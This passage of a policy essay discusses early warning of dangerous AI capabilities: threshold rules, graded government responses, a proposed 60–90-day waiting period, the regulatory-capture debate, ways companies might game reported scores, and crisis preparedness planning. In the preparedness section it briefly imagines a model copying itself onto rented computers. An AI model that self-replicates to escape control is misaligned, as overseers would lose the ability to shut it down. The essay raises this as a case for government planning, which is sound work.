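Passing reports on does not ensure that anyone acts on them. The former CISA head recalls that before the attacks of 11 September 2001, different parts of the US government held separate warnings and nobody put them together. The op-ed proposes that a council of AI developers and intelligence officials meet weekly to identify the most dangerous plausible explanation of the latest signals. Its assessment would go to one senior White House official with the authority to order more tests or convene an emergency response. CISA had already brought competing companies together to share threat information, but that group did not meet weekly and had no official who was required to make a decision.

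### From a signal to a decision

Officials need to set the threshold before they see the result. Otherwise the company, its rivals and several ministries will argue about what counts as dangerous while the model is in use. The rule also has to cover uncertain results, such as Anthropic's private estimate in August 2026 of a speed-up just below its threshold of two. A rule that required an estimate above two would not have applied, but one that required only a one-in-four chance that the true speed-up was above two probably would have.

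How strong the response should be depends on what a mistake would cost. Weather forecasters have a simple rule for deciding whether to act on an uncertain warning:

act if: chance that the warning is true > cost of acting ÷ loss that acting would prevent

In the earlier example of a fairly good indicator, only 31 percent of alarms were true. Here is how a government might respond to such an alarm about exploit writing, with invented costs:

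| Response | Who decides | Time limit | Cost | Loss prevented if the alarm is true | Worth doing above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the tests | Head of the AI institute | 3 days | $1 million | $100 million | 1% |
| Press software owners to install updates | Head of the cyber agency | 7 days | $50 million | $500 million | 10% |
| Hold the model back for 90 days | One named minister | 14 days | $3 billion | $5 billion | 60% |

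When the chance that an alarm is true is 31 percent, the government should repeat the tests and press for updates, but not yet hold the model back. Suppose the repeated tests are right nine times in ten, whether or not the danger is real. A second positive result then multiplies the odds by nine, from 4 to 9 up to 4 to 1, which raises the chance that the alarm is true to 80 percent. That is high enough to justify holding the model back. By responding in steps, a government can use an indicator even if most of its alarms are false.

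The time limits need a default outcome, or an official could let a deadline pass by doing nothing. Responses that impose little burden could start automatically unless the official cancels them in writing. A more burdensome response could start as a short hold that lapses unless the minister renews it.

False alarms do harm beyond their financial cost. Holding back a model that finds software flaws delays the repair of those flaws, so any hold should probably exempt trusted defenders, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos Preview to selected partners. Repeated false alarms will also make officials hesitate to stop the next model, even if it is dangerous.

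### Amodei's speed limit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a federal law with several of these features. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. The government could follow a defined procedure to block any release, training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, adds that the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and that capability thresholds would stop models whose safety and security had not kept up.

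The newest element is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models. An agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Any much stronger model triggers the wait, so no one has to predict a jump. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February, and a wait from that day would have lasted until 25 April or 25 May. That is plenty of time for a round of tests, which took AISI four days for GPT-6.2 Astra, but too little to build a new cyber range. However, the wait restricts only one use of a model, and Anthropic could still have sold Mythos Preview to anyone during those weeks. To guard against AI-written exploits, the government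 would have had to rely on its power to block a release.

The wait would also cause less delay than it seems to, because research would continue in the meantime with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, even on the generous assumption that it applied to every small improvement. Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they do not confirm each other.

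Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 to pressure from investors to keep up in the race. Amodei calls the shorter wait an experiment and may extend it. A legal wait would reduce that pressure, because American rivals would have to wait too.

### The charge of regulatory capture

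David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that audits and evaluators are fixed costs that a giant can absorb but a startup cannot. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1 percent of revenue at a company with $20 billion in sales and all the revenue at one with $20 million.

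The charge is easy to believe because Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow down, as Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay on the subject in September. Karpf also asked whether the industry should police itself at all.

How far the charge holds depends on the law's threshold. In October Sacks had objected to a draft bill, which he attributed to Anthropic, that would treat models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said this would eventually cover much smaller companies. Sacks is right about that, because a fixed amount of compute becomes cheaper every year. A threshold that moved with the frontier, such as a score within ten points of the current record, would exclude most startups. But it would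 also stop covering models as dangerous as last year's best, and small companies can release such models too.

The objection is weakest against the waiting period, which imposes a delay instead of fees and affects only companies that build much stronger models. It is stronger against the audits and resident evaluators.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) says Sacks would rather let people sue for damage. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but courts act after the harm, so lawsuits give the government no warning. Amodei wants both lawsuits and new rules. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which he writes that complying with the new rules should not protect a company from being sued, and that states should mostly be free to go further than federal law.

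### When companies manage the numbers

Once a figure can delay a product, the company that reports it has a reason to keep it low. The company could test a new model half-heartedly, declare that training has not finished, or split a jump into smaller steps. Suppose a model must wait for release if it is at least 5 points stronger than the company's previous one. A developer that introduces three models, each 4 points stronger than the last, gains 12 points without waiting. If each model were instead compared with the last one that completed the wait, the second model would have to wait because it is 8 points stronger.

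Evaluators inside the company could spot some of this, especially if they could choose which models to test and when. A company should lose much less by reporting a worrying score than by hiding it, or companies will have a reason to hide bad scores. Graded responses help because a small change in a score then brings only a small change in how the company is treated.

Lifland doubts that any of this will avoid disputes, because the science of assessing AI risk is too weak to settle whether a particular model is safe. Lifland still wants governments to have the power to block models, but sees more promise in capping how much compute companies may use for AI research. A cap would apply all the time, so nobody would have to agree that an alarm had gone off.

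### Preparing instead of predicting

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that if governments cannot foresee jumps in AI capability, they should stop trying and prepare for whatever comes. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's official list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but the plans for it did not allow for people spreading a disease without symptoms, as happened with COVID-19. Britain's risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year, which excludes much of what people fear from AI. Governments that disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed may do nothing, as has happened in climate negotiations.

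Their alternative starts with a varied set of crises, chosen without regard to how likely each one is. For each crisis, planners ask which powers and skills the government would need, whether it could use them in time, and whether anything else could replace them. For example, if a model copied itself onto rented computers, who would notice, which agency would be in charge, and could it legally order the computers shut down? Officials can ask these questions without knowing the odds of such an event.

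In a small trial, Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of 65 such capabilities. Two of them, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked near the top under almost every strategy they tried. If that result holds up, a government could start on those two before settling any argument about probabilities. Some loss-of-control crises needed as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so a single gap could ruin the response. No capability had more than two ratings, and the team treats the results as illustrative.

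The trial also found that governments could use most of the capabilities in time only if they had prepared them beforehand. That is a good argument for starting now, and it also means that an alarm is of little use to a government that waits for it before preparing. But some responses still depend on knowing which model is dangerous, and what it can do:

| Response | When the work has to start | What a warning adds |
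|---|---|---|
| Faster software updates in hospitals and power companies | Now, since it helps against any attacker | Which software to repair first |
| Harder cyber tests | About five months ahead | Little, because the trend already shows the need |
| Protecting a new model from theft | Before training ends | How much protection it needs |
| Blocking a release | A law beforehand, then days | Which model to block |
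| Tracking the world's AI chips | Years ahead | Almost nothing, because by then it may be too late |

The case for preparation is strong enough that most of the money and effort should go to work that doesn't depend on advance warning. The AI Futures Project argues that the US government could already order American companies to slow down, with essentially no further preparation. If so, the government only needs to decide to act, and an alarm might help prompt that decision.

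Warning matters most for blocking a release. According to *The Closing Window*, training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. The best open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Once a developer has published such a model, no emergency team can recall every copy. The paper rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, and losing track of existing chips as difficult to reverse.

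Preparation also makes late or imperfect indicators more useful. In the earlier example of a statistic on data centre spending, the government spent six months of its warning setting up a testing team and planning repairs. A government that already had the team and the plans could have used those months to test models and repair software.
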